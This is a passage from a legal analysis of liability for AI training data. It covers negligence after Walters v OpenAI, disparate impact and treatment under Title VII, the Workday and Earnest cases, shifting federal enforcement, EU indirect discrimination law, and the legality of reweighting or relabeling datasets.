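*Walters* is a weak precedent on care. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent grounds for the decision, so Walters would have lost even if OpenAI had been careless. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Walters admitted that the output had done him no damage. Browning (2026), in a law review article on libel by chatbots, thinks the result depended heavily on the parties, the judge and Georgia law. Browning also compares developers to news organizations that hire reporters and set workplace rules, because people at an AI company consciously select the training data and tune the feedback.

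The judge's reliance on industry practice is more troubling. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller firms may not. *The T.J. Hooper* offers a way around this, because even the best firm in an industry can omit a cheap precaution. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, argues more optimistically that the ruling encourages all generative AI companies to reduce falsehoods. That is plausible if plaintiffs test companies' accounts of their efforts, but if nobody challenges a company's expert, describing its precautions well may cost the company less than improving them.

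Other plaintiffs may do better. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Unlike Walters, these plaintiffs allege serious injuries. If they criticize the training data, they will need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done with it.

### How negligence differs from design defect

Hand's formula and the risk-utility test are nearly the same, since both compare the harm that a change would have prevented with the cost of making it. The same evidence about a filter will often decide both the negligence claim and the design-defect claim, and plaintiffs usually bring the two together. But one claim may succeed where the other fails, for several reasons.

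A negligence claim can rest on a firm's failure to check its data. For the mole app, the plaintiff can argue that the firm should have audited its labels, and then show that an audit would have found the misaligned row. The court doesn't have to decide whether that error was a design defect or a manufacturing defect. In a design claim, the plaintiff would instead compare the app with one trained on a better dataset.

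However, the plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to prove that the developer was careless, which Walters failed to do, while in a California design case *Barker* can shift the burden of proof to the maker. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court also allowed plaintiffs in strict liability cases to use later repairs as evidence, although state law excludes them as proof of negligence. The plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could therefore try to use OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update to support their design claims, if that version was involved in their injuries.

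The applicant rejected by the résumé screener is unlikely to recover damages in negligence. Courts generally refuse to award them for purely financial losses, and a lost job opportunity is usually purely financial.

### Doubts about using negligence for AI

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that injured people will regularly lose these cases. The article is mainly about people who use AI, such as doctors. A doctor who relies on a generally accurate diagnostic tool has acted reasonably even when the tool is wrong about a particular patient, and may be unable to detect the error. Mistakes that would once have been someone's fault become a statistical certainty built into the technology. Selbst doubts that courts can solve this just by learning about AI, and thinks legislators may have to require systems that people can interpret.

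This argument is weaker against developers. The doctor sees one patient at a time, but a developer can test a model on thousands of cases before releasing it and measure how often it fails and for whom. A plaintiff can then argue that the error rate was too high given the cost of reducing it, without showing that anyone could have predicted the particular mistake. How far courts will accept such a claim when a model does something unexpected is a separate question of foreseeability.

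Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, examines what standard of care developers should meet. In ordinary malpractice cases, courts mostly judge doctors by the customs of their profession, so a doctor who follows an accepted practice is usually not liable, even if a jury would have preferred another. Choi earlier proposed similar treatment for software developers, because experts disagree so much about how to write safe code. But in *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argues that AI developers are different because their methods may become uniform enough for courts to apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and because society does not yet depend on AI as it does on other software. For now, Choi thinks strict liability is more suitable.

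A professional standard would be a poor fit for training data at present. Developers keep much of their curation secret, so an outsider would struggle to prove what the custom is. Following the custom would usually be enough to avoid liability, so the firms that set the custom would be hard to sue, and *The T.J. Hooper* would no longer help plaintiffs. Choi's preference for strict liability avoids these difficulties, but it depends partly on AI being inessential, which becomes less true as more people rely on it for work. In a *Lawfare* article, also published in 2024, Choi makes a case for negligence because it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. For a complaint about data, those are the people who chose the sources and wrote the raters' instructions.

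Selbst also points out that a model's errors may fall mainly on one group, a problem that testing does not solve. If the mole firm could spend $1 million on more photographs of dark skin and prevent $800,000 of expected harm, Hand's formula would let it decline, even if a dark-skinned user were four times as likely as a light-skinned one to have a cancer missed. If twice as many dark-skinned people used the app, the photographs would prevent $1.6 million of harm, and the firm would be negligent not to buy them, although each person's risk would be unchanged. The firm could still be negligent for failing to warn dark-skinned users about the higher error rate, since a warning costs almost nothing, but users who heeded the warning would still lack a reliable app.

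## Datasets as a cause of disparate impact

The mole firm can escape liability under Hand's formula because the formula adds up harm across all users, whereas disparate impact law compares groups. An employer can take every reasonable precaution, intend no harm, and still have to justify a screening tool that rejects women more often than men.

The Supreme Court read this rule into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded many more Black workers than white ones, and neither had much to do with doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the justices held that Title VII covers the consequences of an employment practice as well as the motive for it.

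### Title VII's three steps

Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must prove that "a particular employment practice" causes the disparity, and the employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the burden returns to the applicant to show a less discriminatory alternative that would also serve the employer's needs. For a résumé screener, that alternative could be the same software trained on different data.

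### Dataset, model or whole process

Employers screen people with a trained model, not with the dataset itself, so the most natural "practice" is the use of the model. The dataset helps explain why the model scores groups differently.

An applicant could instead name the decision to train on past hires as the challenged practice. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) offers some support, because the Supreme Court allowed a disparate impact challenge to a bank's practice of leaving promotions to supervisors' judgment, which was also a choice about how to decide rather than a test. Naming the training decision would force the employer to defend its use of "hired" as the label, which is probably the weakest part of its case. But applicants seldom know before discovery which labels a developer used, so it is safer to start with the model.

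Challenging the whole hiring process is riskier. The statute requires proof that each challenged practice causes a disparity, except where the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis". If a screener rejects applicants before any interview, an expert can separate the two stages by comparing groups' pass rates at the screening stage. The exception is more useful to a plaintiff if recruiters see a score but follow it inconsistently and keep no record of when they did.

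It should also help if the applicant is asked to identify which of the model's inputs caused the disparity. The screener may use hundreds of inputs, and the effect of a gap in employment may depend on the applicant's college and last job title. In 1991 Congress designated a memorandum as the official legislative history of this part of the law. Under that memorandum, a court may treat "functionally-integrated" parts of a test as one practice, such as height and weight requirements that together measured strength. A model's inputs fit that description well.

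The employer also cannot defend a biased screener by favoring women at the interview stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defense to a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test.

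### How past bias gets into a dataset

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, is the best-known account of how datasets can cause disparate impact. It shows that a model can disadvantage a group even though nobody involved wants it to.

One of their examples is a London medical school that used a computer program to sort applicants in the 1980s. The school had built the program to reproduce its earlier admissions decisions. Its staff had disfavored women and ethnic minorities in those decisions, so the program did too. The invented résumé screener has the same fault because its label "hired" records managers' decisions, and the model is trained to treat those decisions as correct answers.

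Sampling can produce a disparate impact even when every label is accurate. Boston offered residents an app that used the motion sensors in their phones to detect potholes. Poorer neighborhoods had fewer smartphones, so the app risked undercounting potholes there. Similarly, an employer that has hired few women has few records of how women perform, and a model trained on those records will make less reliable predictions about women.

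Somebody also has to choose the outcome that the model predicts. "Good employee" could mean high sales, favorable reviews or many years in the job. If women have been leaving a company early because their managers treated them badly, a model trained to predict length of service may score new female applicants lower. The health-risk algorithm that Hilbert describes went wrong because its designers chose to predict cost as a substitute for illness.

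Deleting the field for sex or race does little to prevent disparate impact, because other fields carry much of the same information. Some of those fields also help predict who will do the job well, so removing them all can make the model less accurate for everyone.

### Whether an accurate model is a defence

Barocas and Selbst were pessimistic about Title VII's second step, where an employer can generally justify a test by showing that it predicts something important about the job. Because machine learning is a method for finding predictive patterns, they concluded that a model which accurately predicts a job-related outcome would usually survive a challenge, even if the pattern it found resulted from earlier discrimination.

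This is persuasive for a model that predicts performance, but less so for the résumé screener, whose accuracy measures only how often it agrees with its labels. It could match 95% of the managers' past decisions without showing who does the work well. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a company defended its tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The label "hired" has the same weakness, and an applicant should be able to cite *Albemarle* to challenge it.

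Better labels don't remove the problem entirely. An employer has performance records only for people it hired. If its managers hired women only when they were outstanding, the records will contain no evidence of how an ordinary woman would have done.

The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that a statistical correlation should not be enough to defend an employer's model. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and makes sense as a measure of the job, and that errors or bias in the data have not distorted it. The statute leaves room for this reading, since it makes the employer prove business necessity, and only the employer and its software supplier can inspect the data. This reading would also give firms that might have to defend their labels in court a good reason to record where those labels came from.

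### Two screeners and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs. The developer trains one version of the screener on past hires and another on employee performance records, then runs both on all 2,000 applications.

| | Trained on past hires | Trained on job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 300 | 280 |
| Women who pass | 200 | 240 |
| Women's pass rate divided by men's | 0.67 | 0.86 |
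| Gap in standard deviations | 5.2 | 2.0 |

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The screener trained on past hires fails with a ratio of 0.67, and the one trained on performance passes with a ratio of 0.86.

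The rule is a rough guide for enforcement and does not define discrimination. One of its limits is that it ignores the number of applicants. If 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but a single extra woman would close the gap. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the difference. A common way to find out is to calculate

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

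where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants and $p$ the pass rate for everyone together. The result is the gap in standard deviations, and the Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three as suspicious. At 2.04, the performance-trained screener is just over the lower figure, so an employer that relied on the four-fifths rule alone could still face a plausible claim.

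Large samples cause the opposite problem. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied and passed the second screener at those same rates, the gap would be 6.4 standard deviations. When a company screens millions of people, almost any difference, however small, will be statistically significant.

The four-fifths ratio also depends on comparing pass rates instead of rejection rates. A screener that passes 99% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.91, well above the 0.8 threshold, but it rejects women at ten times the rate of men.

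For a claim about data, comparing the two versions is more useful than either ratio. The applicants are the same and only the training data has changed, so the choice of data accounts for 60 of the 100 people in the original gap. An employer can blame the applicant pool only for the other 40.

The plaintiff must still show that the second screener serves the employer's needs. If 60% of the people passed by each version would do the job well, the second clearly does. If the second version's figure is only 57%, the employer will argue that it is worse. The employer may also object that the second version passes 520 people instead of 500, which means 20 more interviews. Her expert can answer by raising the passing score until only 500 get through, but will have to recalculate the ratio, because the new cutoff may not remove men and women in proportion.

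### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The applicant also has to show that the employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative. An employer that never considered other training data can argue that it did not refuse any, and an applicant without access to the data can hardly build another model to propose to the employer.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim and colleagues, proposes requiring companies that build or use predictive models for hiring, housing or credit to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory ones. The proposal is based on the finding that many different models can usually perform a prediction task about equally well while affecting groups differently. The paper argues that developers already compare many versions before they release one, so comparing the effects on groups as well should add little to the cost.

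Title VII does not mention a duty to search, and it requires the applicant to propose an alternative. The best textual argument for the duty relies on the second step, business necessity, because a disparity is hardly necessary if the employer could have found and reduced it at little cost. A court that accepted this argument would shift part of the applicant's burden to the employer. That seems justified where only the employer can run the comparison, but judges who read the statute closely may leave the change to Congress.

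In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Barocas and the computer scientists Benjamin Laufer and Manish Raghavan warn that a model can look fairer and equally accurate on the data used to find it, then do worse on new applicants. Anyone who tries enough models will find one that looks good by luck, so the final comparison must use data that wasn't used in the search. They also show that mathematics and computing power limit how well a company can search, though they find these limits weak. Since no formula can settle how far a company must look, they conclude that the legal test has to be whether its efforts were reasonable.

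Much of this work concerns choosing among models trained on the same data. Changing the data offers more possibilities but can take far longer. If the employer already has performance reviews, replacing the label "hired" with one based on them may take a few days. If it has none, the developer may have to wait two years for new employees to produce a record. A reasonable search would surely include a change that takes days, but might not include one that takes years.

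### The claims against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. By his account, he applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onward at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

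He sued Workday instead of the employers. Privacy International's *Workday faces novel class action suit over biased recruitment tools* describes his allegation that the software used data from companies' existing workforces without accounting for historical bias.

The judge dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), the court could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory. Mobley had not yet identified a particular practice.

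Mobley's amended complaint partly survived Workday's motion to dismiss. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be sued as the employers' agent and identified the challenged practice as its use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Workday objected that the tools varied from one employer to the next. Because so many different employers had rejected Mobley, the judge found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component.

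The training data mattered to the next two elements, disparity and causation. Judge Lin reasoned that biased data, together with Mobley's unbroken run of rejections, made it plausible that the tools disproportionately rejected people like him. For causation, she also cited the speed and timing of the rejections, published research on biased algorithms, and Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which had disadvantaged women. But she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday wanted this result, and knowing about it would not be enough.

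So the dataset was part of the explanation for the disparity, and the use of the model was the challenged practice. This division is sensible, but the court had only allegations about the data. We also can't tell from one man's rejections how often younger or white applicants passed. To win, the plaintiffs will need pass rates for different groups, like those given for the two invented screeners.

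In 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for the age claims, which lets other applicants over forty join. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, criticizes the court for mostly referring to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it, although Workday offers several tools. The criticism has some merit, because if the tools were trained on different data, a disparity in one would not prove a disparity in the others.

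Workday next argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts had agreed, but Judge Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. She dismissed certain claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the order of little importance.

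The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday's tools used signs such as employment gaps and medical leave, which often accompany illnesses like cancer and asthma. In June 2026 the judge let the California and disability claims proceed but dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes she had permitted. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that Workday had challenged only the plaintiffs' right to add the allegations about illness, not their substance, so the ruling does not endorse that theory.

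Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if this is true, it does not answer the complaint about biased data, because a screener can learn to mark women down without a field for sex, as the hypothetical developer's did after that field was deleted.

The age claims are easier to defend against than the race claims. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer can defend a practice that burdens older workers by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful method was available. The collective could therefore prove that better training data existed and still lose, while Mobley could win his race claim under Title VII on that ground.

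### Massachusetts and the student lender

On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced that Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, including how it built its models and used AI.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office describes Earnest's refinancing model, for which staff chose factors and weights they thought would predict default. One factor was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state alleged penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained the model on "arbitrary, discretionary human selections" of factors, without firm procedures for checking whether they predicted repayment.

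That phrase is more about choosing variables than choosing examples. Another allegation is closer to the invented résumé screener. Earnest allegedly designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the first model's decisions. If the earlier decisions were unfair, the later model would have learned to repeat them.

The state relied on its consumer protection law as well as the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it could treat Earnest's alleged failure to test its models for disparate impact as an unfair practice in itself. Failing to test is not, however, a violation of Title VII.

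Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and no court ruled on them. The settlement still indicates what a regulator will demand. Earnest must test its lending models for fairness every year, keep an inventory of the data used to train and test each one, and include training data in its compliance program. It also agreed to stop using the college default rate, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

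### The federal retreat

Federal agencies, by contrast, are retreating from disparate impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing them to give such enforcement low priority. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close workers' complaints based only on disparate impact. For AI, the immediate loss was mainly in investigations and guidance. Seyfarth Shaw notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never itself sued an employer over its use of AI, though it had submitted a brief supporting Mobley.

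The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, went further on 9 June 2026 in an opinion for the EEOC. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the agency's approach is unconstitutional because employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory, and it narrows all three steps of the test.

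To plead causation, an applicant would have to allege specific facts from the start showing that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the disparity. Mobley's 2024 complaint, which had no pass rates for other groups, might not have survived. To prove necessity, the employer would only have to show that the practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. It could easily describe copying its managers' past choices as a rational way to save them time, so even the screener trained on past hires might pass. An applicant who proposed an alternative practice would lose if its cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, and evidence about a model trained on different data is nearly always debatable.

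The opinion has some support in recent cases. The Supreme Court warned in 2015 that disparate impact liability without adequate safeguards would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

But Title VII's text and history are harder to reconcile with the opinion. *Griggs* itself imposed liability after the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. In 1991 Congress said it was codifying the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove* (1989), which had made disparate-impact claims harder to win. It also tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless quotes the *Wards Cove* requirement that an alternative be equally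 effective, taking cost into account. *Wards Cove* took that language from an opinion in *Watson* that only four justices joined.

The opinion also calls the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. According to Mondaq, the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, were still in the Code of Federal Regulations after the opinion. The EEOC's agenda projected a final repeal of its version in November 2026, effective January 2027. National Law Review reports that this would not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the proposal as under White House review. The federal personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July.

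Other agencies have made similar changes. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

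Federal agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help prove it. Agencies could therefore still pursue a developer that selected training data to exclude a racial group. The office's opinion expressly leaves age discrimination aside, so it does not address the claims the court has certified against Workday.

### Private suits and state law

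An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind judges. A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving notice of the right to sue. But the applicant loses the help of an agency that might have used its own powers to obtain the employer's records. Few individuals can pay an expert to examine a model, so private cases are likely to depend on large groups of plaintiffs, as in *Mobley*.

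Information may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC moved to end the annual reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of companies must submit, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). These reports can reveal which employers have unusually few women or Black workers and so deserve a closer look, though they do not show how a screening model scores applicants.

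Employers would take a considerable risk if they stopped testing their software because federal enforcement has declined. Private plaintiffs can sue over decisions made now, and a later administration could revive enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders regard the opinion itself as a risk to employers.

States can apply their own laws, whatever federal agencies decide. California's employment law is already part of the case against Workday. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. In lending, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the laws Massachusetts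 used against Earnest. If states could no longer use that federal theory, they would have to bring similar cases under their own laws.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under directives on sex, race and other grounds, an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" is unlawful if it would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law has no four-fifths rule, and the words "would put" mean that a claimant does not always need statistics about past applicants.

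Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to justify the practice. If another dataset would have met the employer's needs with less harm to women, training on past hires was probably not necessary. An American applicant has to prove the equivalent point at the third step of the disparate impact test.

The European Court of Justice also makes some allowance for claimants who cannot see how an employer makes its decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The court held that the employer had to prove the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count toward a presumption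 of discrimination. An employer that will not explain what data its screener was trained on could face the same inference.

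## When choosing or rebalancing data is intentional discrimination

Disparate treatment, unlike disparate impact, depends on motive. A developer that learns its records are biased can train on them anyway or correct them, and rejected applicants may call either choice intentional discrimination. Title VII protects men as well as women, so a man who is rejected after a correction can sue too.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

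In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The state must have chosen a rule at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its harm to a group. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who qualified for certain state jobs above every non-veteran, and fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women. Helen Feeney earned the second-best score on one exam but came sixth on the list, behind five male veterans. The Court upheld the rule 7–2, although its effect on women was obvious in advance.

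*Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, which restrains governments, but courts draw the same distinction for private employers under Title VII. Judge Lin followed it in *Mobley* when she dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

Suppose the firm that makes the résumé screener tests it before release and finds that women pass at two-thirds the rate of men. The firm sells it anyway because collecting better labels would delay the launch. Under *Feeney* this is not intentional discrimination, because the firm would presumably have kept to its schedule even if the screener had favored women. The firm's knowledge of the disparity could lose it a negligence case, but it is weak evidence of intent. The case for intent is weaker still if the firm never ran the test.

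Knowledge can still be evidence of purpose. *Feeney* lets a court infer a purpose from an inevitable result, though the inference fails if a legitimate aim explains the choice. If the firm had a second version that was fairer, cheaper and just as accurate, but kept selling the first, a jury could reasonably question its motive. An email saying that the client likes its teams the way they are would suggest that the firm kept selling the first version to preserve the makeup of those teams.

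A developer can discriminate intentionally without any hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the city made female employees pay more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII even though the statistic was true. So a firm has a weak defense if it keeps sex in its data to improve predictions and lets the model score women lower because of their sex.

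Deleting the field does not help a firm that deliberately picks a substitute. Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) describes a designer who uses racial data to find close proxies for race and then trains a model to exclude people who have them. That is disparate treatment even though the finished model does not use race as an input. The invented screener also uses proxies, such as a women's college, but they emerged during training, and nobody chose them for their effect on women.

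The managers whose decisions became the labels may have rejected women deliberately. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination over military service, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased colleague to fire someone. An applicant might compare the managers to that supervisor and the model to the colleague. But *Staub* required the supervisor to have intended the firing, and a manager who rejected a woman in 2019 did not intend to reject someone who applied in 2026. The argument is stronger if managers are still labeling applications and know that the labels will train the screener.

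### The exams New Haven threw out

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. No Black candidate scored high enough to be considered for the positions open at the time. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who had sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. An employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid a disparate impact only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" to believe it would otherwise be liable. A racial gap in the results was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative,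 and the majority found no strong evidence of either.

The Supreme Court added that if Black firefighters sued New Haven for using the test results, the city could defend itself by arguing that discarding the results would have made it liable to white firefighters. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, did sue, arguing that the written exam counted for too much of the final score. In 2011 a federal appeals court let his case proceed despite *Ricci*.

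*Ricci*'s limits on developers depend on why the city lost. Kim reads the decision as protecting candidates who had spent time and money studying for an exam the city had promised to use. On this reading, an employer can replace its screener before the next applicants arrive. To support this, Kim cites a 2013 appeals court ruling that rejected a white candidate's challenge to a new promotion test in Buffalo. Other scholars, including Barocas and Selbst, think *Ricci* may also limit changes made in advance. The opinion offers some support for this view, since it says New Haven rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white". But the majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race.

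The opinion describes a practice that closely resembles rebalancing training data. The company that wrote the exams deliberately oversampled minority firefighters in its interviews and surveys so that the questions would not favor white candidates. Kim points out that the majority seemed to approve of this.

How strongly *Ricci* counts against a correction therefore depends largely on timing. If the employer switches to a screener trained on job performance in March and uses it for applications in April, *Ricci* is a weak precedent against the switch. If the employer has already told 500 people that they passed, then notices the low number of women and rescores everybody, its position is much closer to New Haven's.

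### Four ways to correct a dataset

Collecting more examples is the safest correction. If the firm has few records of women's performance, it can look for more and still evaluate men with the same model as everyone else. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), a federal appeals court held that an employer did not discriminate against men by advertising more widely to attract women and minorities, because the law does not recognize facing more competition as a harm. Kim applies similar reasoning to oversampling, which means giving a group a larger share of the data than it has of the population.

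More data will not correct bad labels. If managers rejected qualified women, adding thousands more of their decisions will teach the model the same preference more reliably.

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. Suppose the managers hired 400 of the 800 men in the records and 40 of the 200 women. The firm could give every woman's record a weight of four, which is equivalent to including it four times. Men and women would then count equally overall, but the model would still learn from hiring rates of 50% for men and 20% for women.

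A method that the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012 removes that gap by giving each record the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

where each $P$ is a share of the whole dataset. A hired woman gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.44 ÷ 0.04, or 2.2, and a hired man gets 0.88. A rejected woman gets 0.7 and a rejected man 1.12. The weighted hiring rate is then 44% for both sexes.

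A male applicant would object that the firm counted a hired man less than half as much as a hired woman. The firm could reply that the weights apply to people who applied years ago, and that nobody adds points to a new application because of the applicant's sex. This reply is fairly good, but the method aims at equal rates, which makes it riskier than the simple weight of four. The firm would have a stronger defense with evidence that the women in the records were as qualified as the men, because the weights would then correct a known error.

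Changing labels can be safe or very risky, depending on how the firm does it. Kim regards replacing "hired" with a measure of job performance for everyone as a clearly lawful decision about what to predict, even when concern about race prompts it. Kim says the same about discarding supervisors' evaluations that rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. But if the firm changed "not hired" to "hired" on women's records until men's and women's hiring rates matched, it would be inventing outcomes based on sex. Having reviewers reassess all the rejected applications without seeing names would be easier to defend.

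Using different thresholds for different groups carries the most legal risk. If 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women pass the screener, the employer could lower the passing score for women until 300 of them pass. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex. Kim notes that a model using only résumé data might not count as a "test", but expects courts to object anyway because the employer would be using a protected trait to set the proportion of each group that passes.

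Many vendors try to stay within the law by using demographic data during training and withholding it from the finished model. Kim considers this a sensible but unreliable rule of thumb. A program that keeps deleting inputs until the groups' pass rates match can produce nearly the same result as setting a separate threshold for each group. A firm can more easily defend deleting an input if it can say what was wrong with it, for example that customer reviews reflected racial stereotypes.

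### Kim's dispute with other scholars

Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), assumes that an employer probably commits disparate treatment if it makes its model satisfy a fairness rule based on race. He proposes affirmative action as a defense. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, whom the trade had long excluded. Ho and Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), also expect courts to treat fairness techniques as affirmative action. According to Stanford HAI, their solution relies on government contracting cases that have permitted explicit racial preferences.

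Kim argues that these scholars should first ask whether the employer has discriminated at all, because it needs a defense only if it has. On this view, removing an unfair obstacle does not discriminate against the people who benefited from it. The law also allows many practices that take account of race, such as recording it in the census and recruiting employees with diversity in mind.

Kim also objects to Bent's test for causation, which is to switch off the fairness rule and see whether a rejected white applicant now passes. Kim argues that this test assumes the unadjusted model is the correct one, when developers could have built many others. Small, arbitrary differences in training also change who passes. Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson found that leaving one person out of the training data could alter the predictions for other people, affecting up to 7% of the data.

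This argument is strong for choices made early in development, but weaker once the developer has built and compared two finished models. The screener trained on past hires passed 300 of 1,000 men, and the one trained on job performance passed 280 of the same men. So at least 20 men passed the first and failed the second, and the firm could identify them from its own files. The search for a less discriminatory model would help the employer against a disparate impact claim, but it has also produced evidence for a disparate treatment claim.

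Those 20 men would still have to show that they lost out because of sex. Under *Feeney*, their case would be weaker if the firm changed the labels to predict performance better and accepted that some men would do worse, and stronger if the firm kept adjusting the data until it liked the ratio of men to women.

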